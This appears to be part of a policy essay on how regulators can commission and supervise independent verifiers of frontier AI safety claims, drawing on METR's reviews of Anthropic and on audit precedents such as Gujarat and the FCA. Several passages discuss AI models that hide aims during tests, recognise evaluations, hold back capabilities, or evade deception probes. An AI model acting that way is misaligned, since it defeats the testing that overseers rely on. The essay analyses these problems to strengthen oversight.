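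This is a good reason to be careful about the terms, but not to keep evaluators out. An outsider who can test only finished models also works on the developer's terms, and sees much less. The most important terms cover what happens after a bad finding. Charnock and colleagues mention that a contract could let the developer withdraw before the evaluators publish anything. Such a clause might persuade a nervous company to take part, but a regulator shouldn't rely on an assessment done under it, because the public would see only the results the company was willing to accept.

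### Limits of testing behaviour

Some safety claims are about what a model lacks, such as a hidden aim. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that no amount of testing a model's behaviour can establish such a claim. A model that concealed a hidden aim during every test would produce the same results as a model without one, so a verifier who saw only those results couldn't tell the two apart.

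A safety claim, even a true one, is called "fragile" if no independent party can reproduce the check or if the evidence is the wrong kind to support the conclusion.

Seth and Sankarapu's argument does not apply to much of an assessment. They accept behavioural tests as sufficient for showing that a model has an ability, and for checking bias or performance under specified conditions. If a model walks a tester through a dangerous procedure, it has that ability, whatever its hidden aims. Behavioural tests can therefore show that a model has crossed a capability threshold, but they provide weaker evidence that it hasn't, because the model might be holding back.

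The argument is also about certainty, whereas regulators usually have to work with probabilities. In an invented example, a verifier initially puts the chance that a model has a hidden aim at 10%, and its tests would expose such an aim half the time. If the tests find nothing, the chance falls to about 5%. But if the model recognises every test and behaves well, the tests could never have exposed the aim, so the chance stays at 10%.

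Models sometimes recognise tests. Charnock and colleagues cite a study in which OpenAI's o3 went from mentioning that it was being evaluated in 2% of cases to over 20% during part of its training. They also describe an Anthropic research model that was strongly inclined to join a simulated version of the Hugging Face attack, although Anthropic's automated alignment tests had not detected severe misalignment in it. But the simulation was itself a behavioural test, so the case partly supports using more realistic tests.

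Verifiers can also examine a model's internal activity with a linear probe, which is a simple classifier. In one set of experiments that Seth and Sankarapu cite, probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive answers and wrongly flagged 1% of honest ones. The reliability of a flag depends on how common deception is. If one answer in a thousand were deceptive, about ten of every eleven flagged answers would be honest. Probes also require access to the model's weights or internal activity, which independent verifiers rarely have. Seth and Sankarapu think such methods aren't yet mature enough to close the gap.

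Examining earlier versions of the model can also help in part, because behaviour that was visible halfway through training can disappear from the finished version. A developer can limit what the model can access and monitor what it does, instead of relying on it to behave well. A verifier can test those limits directly, so its report will be stronger if the safety argument depends on them.

### Why "insufficient evidence" must be an allowed finding

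A verifier that may answer only "pass" or "fail" has to guess when the evidence is poor. A pass would then suggest that the system is safe, or a fail that it is dangerous, when the evidence shows neither.

Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report argued that there was very low risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research and development. METR (2026) reviewed the report and found that it didn't adequately support that conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its employees used the model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, because the sample was small, the questions were coarse and people are bad at judging how much AI speeds up their work. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no", and its argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

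METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. Since the model's release, METR's own tests had suggested that it couldn't automate research in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported it doing so. If METR had relied only on the report, it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion.

METR assessed the conclusion separately from the evidence, so it could endorse the conclusion while rejecting the evidence for it. A simple "pass" would have hidden the problems with the survey, and Anthropic might have used the same method for a more capable model. METR also recommended a larger sample and more precise questions, and expected Anthropic to revise the public report.

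*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes a similar result at Google DeepMind, which had argued that a model lacked the abilities it would need to pursue hidden aims against its developer. The reviewers found that the argument had important gaps when judged by the rigour a deployment decision demands, but they attributed these gaps to the state of the field rather than to Google DeepMind. They also worried that published criticism could discourage developers from sharing their safety cases. This worry may tempt a verifier to soften its findings, and a legal duty for developers to share their safety cases would reduce that temptation.

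If verifiers are allowed to answer "insufficient evidence", a cautious one could do so every time to avoid blame. A regulator can limit this by requiring the verifier to name the missing evidence, explain whether the developer refused to provide it or nobody yet knows how to produce it, and give its best estimate anyway. If the developer refused, the regulator should press it to provide the evidence. If nobody can produce the evidence, an official has to decide whether to accept the uncertainty.

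### Public scores for frameworks

Anyone can assess a framework's published text without inside access. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it governs its decisions.

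Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best-scoring competitor on each criterion would have scored 54%, so the low scores aren't only due to impossible standards.

The companies scored lowest in areas that directly affect whether a framework is sufficient. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and most scored near zero on looking for risks not yet identified. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on the role of internal audit.

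These scores measure what companies wrote. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that documented commitments may not reflect practice, that the scoring assessed whether a commitment was present rather than how good it was, and that it involved subjective judgement. A company could raise its score by writing a fuller document without changing its practices.

The quotations and reasoning behind all 780 scores are published, so a second team could rescore a sample and measure how often it agreed with the originals. A regulator should want to see that agreement rate before attaching any legal consequence to a score. A difference of a few points between two companies may reflect the grader more than the frameworks, although the gap between 34% and 8% is harder to explain that way.

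The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index assesses much more than frameworks, using 33 indicators in six domains. Its overall grades can help the public compare companies, but they combine questions that a regulator needs to consider separately.

### What reviews with inside access have found

METR has done most of the published reviews that used confidential evidence, and many of them concern Anthropic. In 2025, METR reviewed Anthropic's pilot report on the risk of sabotage by its own models (METR, 2025). METR saw redacted and unredacted drafts, then obtained more evidence in writing and in conversation. As a result, Anthropic revised its report and METR revised its review several times.

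Such exchanges can correct mistakes before publication, but they make it hard for readers to tell what the verifier first objected to. When Anthropic revised its sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026, METR (2026) left a clearer record by publishing reviews of both versions, with an appendix on how the reviews differed.

METR has also compared companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in its pilot assessment of the danger from AI agents inside their own companies, published as *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR tested internal models, read their reasoning and sent each company a private report. The companies could decide which confidential evidence METR disclosed but had no editorial control, according to backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, a repost of METR's announcements. METR said that no redacted information was important to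 its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise.

#### The dispute over redactions

METR could not make the same claim in November 2026, when it published the results of its eleven weeks at Anthropic. It estimated that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but it would not have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

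METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it removed confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. That is a legitimate safety concern, but a company protecting a commercial lead would give the same reason, and readers can't tell how much each motive contributed.

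METR was free to state its main conclusions about risk, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know where the public argument is incomplete, but they still have to trust METR on the central estimate. Many people did trust it; Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the report had led many to expect faster progress.

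METR's report says that Anthropic could redact any non-public information for this assessment, whereas the terms Anthropic described in October limited redactions to a few categories. The work began in August, before those terms were announced, which may explain the difference. Kalkar and colleagues warn that tensions over publication already threaten the independence of embedded evaluators. The next few METR reports will show whether the narrower redaction terms leave more of the evidence public.

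#### A threshold the company may have crossed

The value of inside access is clearest in METR's companion review of Anthropic's August Risk Report. Anthropic's threshold for automated research depends largely on whether the pace of progress has doubled. The public version of the report said AI was making the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version was less definite, with a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that exceeding two seemed "plausible". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of the company's main indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

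METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models the company had on 15 July was low, but METR thought those models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Someone with only the public report would have had little reason to suspect this.

The finding also exposes a weakness in Anthropic's rules for outside review. Crossing this threshold can make a review compulsory, but Anthropic is the first to judge whether a model has crossed it. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can request a review anyway, but had not done so for the August report when Mowshowitz (2026) discussed it that month in *Anthropic Risk Report*. METR could review the report because it already had access for its wider study. A regulator could avoid relying on such luck by requiring a review whenever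 a company's own estimate comes close to a threshold.

#### Which questions the reviews answered

| Question | What outside reviewers have examined |
|---|---|
| Does the framework contain the required elements? | Stelling and colleagues scored twelve frameworks, but against their own criteria rather than a statute |
| Did the developer keep its promises? | Very little; METR considered whether Anthropic's models had crossed one threshold |
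| Were the tests sound? | METR criticised Anthropic's staff survey, and other reviewers found gaps in Google DeepMind's safety case |
| Do the safeguards work? | METR attacked some of Anthropic's monitoring |
| Is the remaining risk acceptable? | METR judged some risks to be low, but not whether the benefits justified them |
| What should follow in law? | Nothing |

The reviews have been most useful on tests and evidence, where experienced outsiders could find mistakes the company had missed. They assessed the risk of particular models but did not judge sufficiency.

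Compliance has received the least attention. These reviewers examined particular risks and arguments rather than checking a framework clause by clause. Illinois, however, will require auditors to report on compliance from 2028. Much of a compliance review needs only approval records, dated reports and interviews, which reveal far less about how to build a powerful model than the evidence METR has already seen. Developers that have let outsiders study their research therefore have little reason to refuse a compliance review.

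## Choosing and paying verifiers

Even a verifier with full access to a developer can have a reason to be lenient if the developer chooses and pays it, because it could lose next year's contract by writing a harsh report. Illinois's audit law and the FRONTIER Act both let the developer hire the verifier. The best evidence on how much this conflict of interest matters, and on whether a regulator can fix it, comes from an experiment on factory pollution in India.

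### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996, the state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to submit a yearly audit. Each plant in the experiment chose and paid a private firm to do the audit. Auditors visited in three seasons, measured air and water pollutants, and reported to the state's pollution regulator.

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes rules that were strict on paper. Audit teams needed a new certificate every two years, no firm could audit a plant for more than three years in a row, and auditors who filed false reports could lose their certificates. But auditors and factories said a report could cost as little as $200 to $300, less than the cost of taking the measurements.

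With the regulator's help, they ran a two-year experiment on all 473 eligible plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. They chose about half the plants at random for a new system with four parts:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central pool paid auditors a flat fee of about $900, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
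- Engineering colleges that could never compete for these audits repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings came closest to these back-checks earned more.

The other plants kept the old system, under which auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the legal limit. For particles in smoke, auditors reported that 93% of plants complied, but back-checks found 59% broke the limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they were unlikely to attract attention.

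The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement didn't depend on finding better auditors.

Pollution also fell by about a fifth of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely readings vary). Almost all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. The regulator saved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for extreme violations, so plants slightly over the limit risked little from an honest report.

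The experiment tested the four parts as a package, so it can't show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped in the plants under the new system just as payments for accuracy began, which is weaker evidence that those payments helped. Duflo and colleagues think the parts depend on one another because, for example, auditors could pocket higher fees if nobody checked their work. Two years is also too short to show whether auditors and back-checkers would eventually collude.

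### What carries over to AI

Duflo and colleagues believe this conflict of interest exists in every market for third-party audits. AI developers have the same reason as factories to prefer a lenient auditor, but it is less clear that the remedy would work as well for them.

A pollution reading has a right answer that a second team can find with the same equipment. Rerunning a developer's capability test is fairly similar, so a regulator could reward verifiers for accuracy on that work. Competent teams can reach different conclusions when they attack safeguards or judge acceptable risk, so rewarding accuracy there would be unfair and a flat fee is safer. Kalkar and colleagues also oppose paying verifiers more for finding more failures, which could encourage them to pad their reports with trivial ones.

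The experiment also had hundreds of plants and 34 to 42 audit firms each year, while the FRONTIER Act's duty to retain an IVO would probably cover only a few developers. With three verifiers, even random assignment would soon send a verifier back to a developer it had assessed before, so the two could learn what to expect from each other.

Changing verifiers also takes more work in AI. A Gujarat auditor spent about a day at a plant per visit, whereas METR needed eleven weeks at Anthropic to study one question. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year where auditors have to learn a lot about a client. For AI, two or three years might be a reasonable compromise between losing that knowledge and letting the verifier get too close to the developer.

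### Credit ratings before 2008

Before the financial crisis, banks paid credit rating agencies to grade the mortgage-backed securities they sold. Kalkar and colleagues recount that if one agency refused to give a security the top grade, AAA, the bank could go to another. Investors relied on the grades, and many securities backed by risky mortgages were rated AAA when the housing market collapsed.

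Two 2011 studies that Duflo and colleagues cite suggest that the agencies' ratings reflected business interests and not just bad forecasts. Griffin and Tang found that one agency's internal monitoring team judged complex debt securities more accurately than the business-oriented team that rated them, and that the gap between the two teams' judgements predicted later downgrades. Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The ratings differed more where the company-paid agency probably had more business to lose.

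The first study is especially relevant to AI verifiers because the agency already employed people who could make better judgements. Hiring more experts won't make a verifier's reports more reliable if the people who deal with the client decide what the reports say.

### The Independent Foreclosure Review

Mortgage servicers collect loan payments and carry out foreclosures. In 2011, after finding serious weaknesses in how 14 servicers handled foreclosures, US bank regulators ordered each one to hire and pay a consultant to find borrowers it had harmed in 2009 and 2010. The servicers proposed the consultants, and the regulators checked the consultants' independence and approved their contracts.

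About 4.3 million borrowers were eligible, and the consultants planned to review more than 800,000 loans, according to *Foreclosure Review* (2013) by GAO, Congress's audit office. Some files were more than 2,000 pages long, and a full review could take 50 hours. After about 19 months, the consultants had earned almost $2 billion and no harmed borrower had received any money (*OCC’s Thomas Curry Defends $9 Billion Foreclosure Deal With Servicers*, National Mortgage News).

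In January 2013, the regulators ended most of the reviews. Thomas Curry, who led the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), said finishing them would cost far more than the harm they would find. Regulators eventually stopped the reviews at 15 of the 16 servicers then involved, and those 15 agreed to pay $3.9 billion in cash to about 4.4 million borrowers, whether or not anyone had found an error in their files. GAO's *Foreclosure Review* (2014) judged that sum broadly reasonable. But regulators had negotiated it with limited information about the harm, because most of the reviews were unfinished.

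There were signs of conflicts of interest. The OCC dismissed one consultant over concerns about its independence, and many lawmakers objected that banks could hire firms that had worked for them before. The Huffington Post reported that some contractors said bank officers had told them to ignore mistakes.

However, GAO mainly blamed the complexity of the task, vague guidance that kept changing, and weak monitoring. One consultant used about 2,600 test questions and another used 16,000, so similar borrowers could easily have received different results. Letting the regulators choose the consultants wouldn't have fixed that. An AI regulator that asks several verifiers whether risk is "acceptable" without agreeing on a method first could also end up paying for inconsistent results.

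The OCC's own account supports this reading. In *Testimony of Daniel P. Stipano* (2013), the agency's deputy chief counsel admitted that it had underestimated the scale of the work and had not planned it properly. He defended the general practice of requiring banks to hire consultants, which the OCC had done in about 190 of 600 formal enforcement actions from 2008 to 2012, usually for much narrower tasks.

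The OCC also had little power over the consultants. It could make a bank end a contract, but to punish a consultant it had to prove knowing or reckless misconduct that had harmed the bank or was likely to. A 2008 court ruling had made such cases even harder. An AI regulator needs direct authority over verifiers, which the FRONTIER Act's licensing rules would provide.

### When leniency pays

A simple calculation shows how much checking it takes to make leniency a bad business decision. Suppose a verifier that softens a finding keeps a client and gains *G* in future fees. If the regulator catches it, the verifier loses *L*. The regulator back-checks a share *r* of the verifier's findings, and each back-check detects a softened finding with probability *d*. Leniency doesn't pay when:

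r × d × L > G

In an invented example, a verifier would gain $4 million from leniency and lose $20 million if caught, and a back-check detects a softened finding 60% of the time. If the regulator checked every finding, the verifier's expected loss from softening one would be $12 million. The regulator has to check more than a third of the findings to keep the expected loss above the $4 million gain. At Gujarat's back-check rate of 20%, the expected loss is only $2.4 million, so a verifier that cared only about money would soften the finding.

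If the regulator assigned verifiers, reducing the gain from leniency to $1 million, it would need to check only about 8% of findings. If instead its back-checks were half as good, it would have to check two thirds. The quality of back-checks matters most for safeguards, which are hard to back-check.

The more findings a verifier softens, the more likely it is to be caught. With a 20% back-check rate, the chance of catching one softened finding is 12%, but the chance of catching at least one of five is about 47%, if the checks are independent. Back-checks therefore deter habitual leniency better than they deter a verifier from softening the one finding that would have delayed a release.

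Many people who test AI models care about more than money, so the calculation is too pessimistic about some verifiers. But if developers can choose among verifiers, they will tend to find the ones that care mostly about money.

### Whether losing a licence is enough of a threat

Supporters of IVOs reply that a government licence solves this problem. Fathom praises the FRONTIER Act for licensing competing verifiers and letting the government revoke a licence when a verifier's work "does not hold up in the field". A verifier that loses its licence loses all its clients, so it should be unwilling to risk its licence for one client.

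Gujarat's auditors misreported even though they could also lose their certificates. The regulator barely reviewed their reports, so they had little reason to fear that penalty. The case shows that a licensing rule achieves little by itself, but licensing might still work if someone checked the auditors' reports.

Even with checks, the threat does little to deter a verifier with few clients. Suppose its clients are all worth the same and any client it treats strictly will leave. If it is lenient to one client, it risks losing all of them to keep that one. With five clients worth $4 million each, it risks $20 million to keep $4 million, as in the earlier example. The table shows how much the regulator must check, still assuming that a back-check works 60% of the time.

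| Clients | Share of findings the regulator must check |
|---|---|
| 1 | No share is enough |
| 2 | More than 83% |
| 5 | More than 33% |
| 20 | More than 8% |

A verifier with only one client has nothing extra to lose if it is caught being lenient, because it would also lose that client by being strict. If six developers were split equally among three verifiers, each verifier would have two clients, and the regulator would have to repeat nearly all of the verifiers' work to deter leniency. A large consultancy has more to lose because leniency could damage its reputation with other clients, but it may also have a reason to be lenient if it hopes to sell the developer other services.

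The regulator might also hesitate to revoke a licence. If it revoked one of three, the other two verifiers would have to take on developers they didn't know, perhaps just before a major release, and verifiers would know this. Weil accepts that fear of losing a licence gives verifiers some reason to be rigorous, but expects pressure from developers to outweigh it. That seems right, because each verifier would have so few clients. Fines and temporary suspensions would be more believable threats, but stopping developers from choosing their verifiers would be more reliable.

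### Who should choose and who should pay

A developer can pay for an assessment without controlling it if someone else picks the verifier and the fee doesn't depend on the result. The main proposals differ mostly in who picks the verifier.

| Arrangement | Who chooses | Who pays | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer chooses | Developer | Developer | Rewards leniency |
| Regulator assigns | Regulator | Developer, at a set fee | Open to political pressure |
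| Pooled fund | Independent committee | Developers, through compulsory fees | Needs several new institutions |
| Clearinghouse | Clearinghouse | Developers that opt in | Developers can stop paying |
| Mandatory insurance | Insurer | Developer, through premiums | Premiums largely ignore the worst catastrophes |

The one advantage of **letting the developer choose the verifier** is that the developer will probably show more to people it trusts. This matters while verifiers have to negotiate for access, but much less once the law guarantees access.

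**Having the regulator assign verifiers** would be the smallest change to current proposals. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority can already require an independent review of a firm and appoint the reviewer itself, and the firm pays. Congress could keep the FRONTIER Act's licences and have the Under Secretary match verifiers to developers. But officials could send a friendly verifier to a favoured company, or a hostile one to a company they dislike. A lottery among qualified verifiers would make this harder.

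#### A pooled fund

Kalkar and colleagues propose a more elaborate system, in which the law would require companies to pay into a fund in advance, with fees that depend on the complexity of the assessment. Verifiers would bid by submitting a plan, and an independent committee would reject inadequate plans before comparing prices. If several verifiers qualified, they could take turns. A company could object to a verifier that had a documented conflict or lacked the right expertise, but it couldn't pick a replacement.

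The fund would pay verifiers as they completed agreed stages of work, whatever they found. It would also keep a reserve for repeating assessments and investigating incidents. Neither the companies nor the original verifier could block that spending, so a company couldn't avoid a repeat assessment by refusing to pay for it.

Their main precedent is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises the auditors of American public companies and charges those companies compulsory fees. It is a good precedent for collecting fees but not for assigning verifiers, because the companies still hire their own auditors. The evidence for assigning verifiers comes mostly from Gujarat.

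Compulsory fees are important because a fund that relies on voluntary contributions isn't fully independent. Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust for its Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about users' posts, but the board still depends on Meta for further money.

The proposal pays verifiers for following an approved plan, so a verifier that notices something odd partway through may have to justify a change before pursuing it. Kalkar and colleagues allow documented changes, but the contract should also set aside some paid time for unplanned work.

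#### A clearinghouse

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a single federal body to accredit auditors, collect fees and assign audits. It argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence and expertise of federal agencies, and that Congress should make sure agencies can still oversee private auditors.

A single clearinghouse would be easier to set up than the several bodies that Kalkar and colleagues want. But the fees are opt-in, so a developer that disliked its auditors could stop paying. The clearinghouse would then have a reason to please its largest contributors, and the conflict of interest would move from the auditor to the body that assigns it. Making the fees compulsory would fix this.

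For a regulator starting now, with few developers and even fewer verifiers, direct assignment at a set fee is probably the best choice. It removes most of the reward for leniency and doesn't require new institutions. The regulator should collect the fee before the work starts so that the developer can't withhold payment over a finding it dislikes. A pooled fund makes more sense once there are enough verifiers to bid against one another.

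### Insurance instead of verifiers

Under Weil's proposal, insurers with their own money at stake would assess developers themselves or hire specialists, and could make fixes a condition of cover. The government would set the minimum cover and check that insurers could pay claims. Weil argues that neither task requires expertise in AI.

Fire insurers backed Underwriters Laboratories when it began in 1894 because they paid when buildings burned and needed honest assessments of electrical equipment. Insurers have also covered new technologies without a record of past losses, including the first satellites and nuclear reactors. Weil expects insurers to charge AI developers more where evidence is limited, which would reward developers for making their models easier to assess. A new frontier training run or a decision to publish a model's weights would trigger a new assessment.

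The difficulty is with the largest risks. Suppose, to use invented figures, that a developer has an insurance policy that pays up to $1 billion. Each year there is a 1 in 100 chance of an accident that costs $500 million and a 1 in 10,000 chance of a catastrophe that costs $10 trillion.

| | Accident | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Expected yearly cost to society | $5 million | $1 billion |
| Expected yearly cost to the insurer | $5 million | $100,000 |

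The catastrophe's expected harm to society is 200 times the accident's, but the insurer's expected payout is 50 times larger for the accident. A premium based on these payouts would give the developer almost no information about the danger that its safety framework is mainly meant to control.

Weil has several answers. The law could make all frontier developers share the cost of a catastrophe caused by one of them, as American nuclear operators do, and the government could cover losses beyond that. Courts could award punitive damages after near misses. Insurers would have to disclose their risk assessments and would be liable for false ones. Weil also argues that the same precautions often prevent both small and large disasters, citing the Hugging Face breach, where containment failed.

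That last argument is convincing for cyberattacks, which are likely to produce many ordinary claims before they produce a catastrophe. It is weaker for biological weapons, because a model that can help someone make one may cause no insurable losses until somebody succeeds. Insurance could usefully add to a verifier's work, but it can't replace the verifier for the risks that frameworks are written to address.

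### Conflicts that remain

A verifier that can't lose its audit contract may still hope to sell the same developer other services. Brundage and colleagues want restrictions on such services, as in financial auditing, along with public registers of conflicts of interest. A ban on consulting should also last for some time after the assessment, so that the developer can't reward a favorable result with a later contract.

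A ban on selling services to Anthropic could still miss some business ties. Accenture, for example, is a major customer of Anthropic as well as its evaluator. The ban should cover significant business in both directions, even though this would exclude some of the few firms large enough to do the work.

Staff who move between developers and verifiers create a similar problem. A tester who hopes to work for a developer next year may not want to embarrass it, and one who has just left may be judging a former team's work. Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods. But the people who best understand frontier models have often worked for the companies that build them, so a ban on all former employees would leave few qualified testers. A more practical rule would bar testers from assessing their former employer for a year or two, and bar lead assessors from joining a company soon after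 assessing it.

Brundage and colleagues point out that many frontier AI experts own shares in AI companies. Owning shares in the developer under review is a conflict of interest, and so is owning shares in a competitor, because the owner could profit from a harsh report.

A shared outlook is harder to deal with. Kalkar and colleagues warn that independent evaluation could fall under the influence of an ideology as well as an industry. Verifiers and developers may have trained in the same places and worry about the same risks, so they may overlook the same danger. The Gujarat reforms wouldn't help, because they worked by giving better incentives to auditors who were mostly hiding the truth or not bothering to find it. A verifier that sincerely believes a weak test is good enough will report the same thing whoever pays, and a back-checker with the same background will agree.

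The regulator can reduce this risk by putting someone with a different background on each team, such as a laboratory biologist or an aviation safety engineer, and letting that person publish a dissent.

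## Using verifiers' reports and supervising the verifiers

A verifier with full access and no reason to be lenient can still be wrong. When a report arrives, the regulator has to check the report's limits, question the people who wrote it, repeat some of their work, reach its own decision and act.

### How Britain's financial regulator uses outside reviewers

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) commissions outside reports and decides for itself what to do about them. Under a law passed in 2000, it can order a review of a financial firm by a "skilled person", such as an accountant, lawyer or technology specialist. The FCA sets the scope, and the firm pays.

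The FCA's *SUP 5 Reports by skilled persons*, the rulebook chapter on these reviews, lets the FCA appoint the reviewer or tell the firm to do so. If the firm appoints the reviewer, the FCA must approve its choice. The FCA considers the reviewer's skills, conflicts of interest and detachment. For example, a consultant who helped develop a computer system may be the wrong person to judge whether the system is adequate.

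If the firm hires the reviewer, their contract has to protect the FCA:

- The reviewer must tell the FCA about any suspected breach that could matter to its decisions about the firm.
- The firm gives up any right to confidentiality that would prevent this.
- The FCA can enforce these terms itself.
- Nobody can change them without the FCA's consent.

The firm must give the reviewer reasonable help, including access to its records, and the law also requires the firm's suppliers to help. A similar rule for AI could cover the cloud companies that run a developer's models and the contractors that label its data.

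The FCA commissioned 31 reviews in the year to March 2026, and 11 firms carried them out, according to its *Skilled person reports 2025/26*. Twelve concerned financial crime and only one concerned technology. The 19 reviews completed that year cost £47.6 million, an average of about £2.5 million each. The FCA's *Skilled person reviews* lists eight more for April to June 2026.

The FCA appointed the reviewer itself in only five of the 31 cases, and in none of the eight. In the rest, the firm under review chose the reviewer and asked the FCA for approval, so the reviewer had some reason to please the firm. The FCA's guidance suggests appointing directly when a matter is urgent or sensitive, or when one review covers several firms. Most assessments of frontier models would be urgent, sensitive or both, which is another reason for an AI regulator to appoint verifiers directly.

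The figures show that a regulator can run such a system routinely, but not whether it uses the reports to make good decisions. They include the number, subject and cost of reviews but omit how often the FCA disagreed with a reviewer.

### From the report to a decision

Suppose a verifier reports that four testers attacked a developer's biological safeguard for three weeks and found no serious weakness. An official should first check what the report covers. Brundage and colleagues want every audit report to state its scope, level of assurance, conclusions, reasoning and recommendations. Kalkar and colleagues also want the verifier to list what it left out and explain how each omission limits the conclusion. For example, if the testers used only a chat window, they learned little about how the safeguard performs when the model works as an agent with access to laboratory software.

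The official also needs to know when the finding will expire. Brundage and colleagues propose that each finding state the assumptions it depends on and lapse automatically when one of them stops being true. This finding might lapse if the developer retrained its classifiers or exempted a new group of customers from them. The developer would then need a new finding, so the regulator wouldn't have to prove that the safeguard had become weaker. But the rule works only if developers have to report such changes promptly.

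Next, the official should ask the testers which attack came closest to succeeding, how many hours the most experienced tester spent on it, and what the team wanted to try but couldn't. The FCA can hold this kind of conversation without the firm present, which makes it easier for a reviewer to admit doubts.

The FCA can also ask for working papers, source data and any drafts that the reviewer gave the firm. A regulator with every draft could see which criticisms were removed before publication and ask why. The FCA says it usually doesn't need source data or working papers, and it considers the cost before asking. But an AI regulator should ask for attack logs by default, because they show how hard the testers tried.

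After repeating some of the work, the regulator should write its own decision, separate from the verifier's report. The decision should say which findings the regulator accepts, what it checked itself, and why it considers the remaining risk acceptable or not, without simply copying the verifier's reasoning. In this example, the official could accept that the testers found no weakness in the chat version but refuse to treat the agent version as tested.

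Depending on its legal powers, the regulator might then demand the missing evidence, order a fix by a certain date or restrict the model. If it orders a fix, someone other than the developer should repeat the attack that worked. The FCA similarly uses skilled persons to report on whether a firm is carrying out a plan to put things right.

If a verifier's report suggests that the developer broke the law, the regulator should probably start its own investigation. Under its guidance, the FCA tends to use its own investigators to gather evidence for possible enforcement, and skilled persons for expert analysis and recommendations. Employees may also stop talking to a verifier that also gathers evidence for prosecutors.

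### How much work to repeat

Financial auditing gives some idea of how many mistakes to expect from verifiers. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board found that the auditor had signed an opinion without enough evidence in 39% of the audits it reviewed in its 2024 inspections, down from 46% the year before. The rate was 20% at the four largest firms.

Those rates probably overstate how often auditors make such mistakes, because inspectors deliberately review many higher-risk audits. An opinion can also be correct even if the auditor didn't gather enough evidence for it. Still, auditors make these mistakes despite having detailed standards, long experience and regular inspections. AI verifiers have little of any of these, so a regulator shouldn't assume their mistakes will be rare.

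If a share *p* of a verifier's findings are wrong, and the regulator repeats *n* of them chosen at random, then:

Chance of catching at least one wrong finding = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 10% are wrong, each repeat has a 90% chance of landing on a correct finding. The chance that 29 repeats all do so is 0.9²⁹, or about 5%, which leaves a 95% chance of catching at least one mistake. The rarer the mistakes, the more repeats the regulator needs:

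| Share of findings that are wrong | Repeats needed for a 95% chance of catching one |
|---|---|
| 20% | 14 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |

The formula assumes that the verifier has made a large number of findings and that a repeat always reveals a mistake if there is one. If a verifier had made only 40 findings and four were wrong, 21 repeats would be enough. But if repeats revealed only 60% of mistakes, as in the earlier example of a lenient verifier, the regulator would need 49 repeats instead of 29.

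Repeating 29 checks is practical for approval records, which an official might check in an hour each. It is much harder for technical tests. If each repeat takes two specialists three weeks, 29 repeats take 174 person-weeks, or the work of nearly four specialists for a year. A single pair would need 87 weeks, and the developer would probably have replaced the model by then.

If the regulator had time to repeat only five tests and 10% of the findings were wrong, it would have a 41% chance of catching a mistake. If it found no mistakes in those five, the result would still be consistent with an error rate of up to about 45%. A small sample of technical work can reveal a very careless verifier but can't show that a verifier is good. The regulator should also keep separate results for records and technical tests, since 29 correct approval dates don't show whether the safeguards work.

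#### Chosen by officials or at random

A regulator that can repeat only a few tests has to decide which ones. A second experiment in Gujarat suggests that officials' judgement is valuable in making that choice. The economists who studied the state's pollution auditors also worked with its regulator on the regulator's own factory inspections, and *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports the results.

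The study covered 960 plants. The regulator roughly doubled the number of inspections at a randomly chosen half of them, but had to assign the extra visits at random instead of choosing where to send inspectors. The plants in this half complied only slightly more than the others. Inspectors found fewer extreme polluters on the random visits than on the visits that officials had chosen.

Duflo and colleagues then built a model of how officials made these choices. They estimated that half the plants would normally get less than one inspection a year, while the plants that officials expected to be dirtiest might get ten. In their simulations, inspections of plants that officials chose reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random inspections, even though the officials had poor information about pollution.

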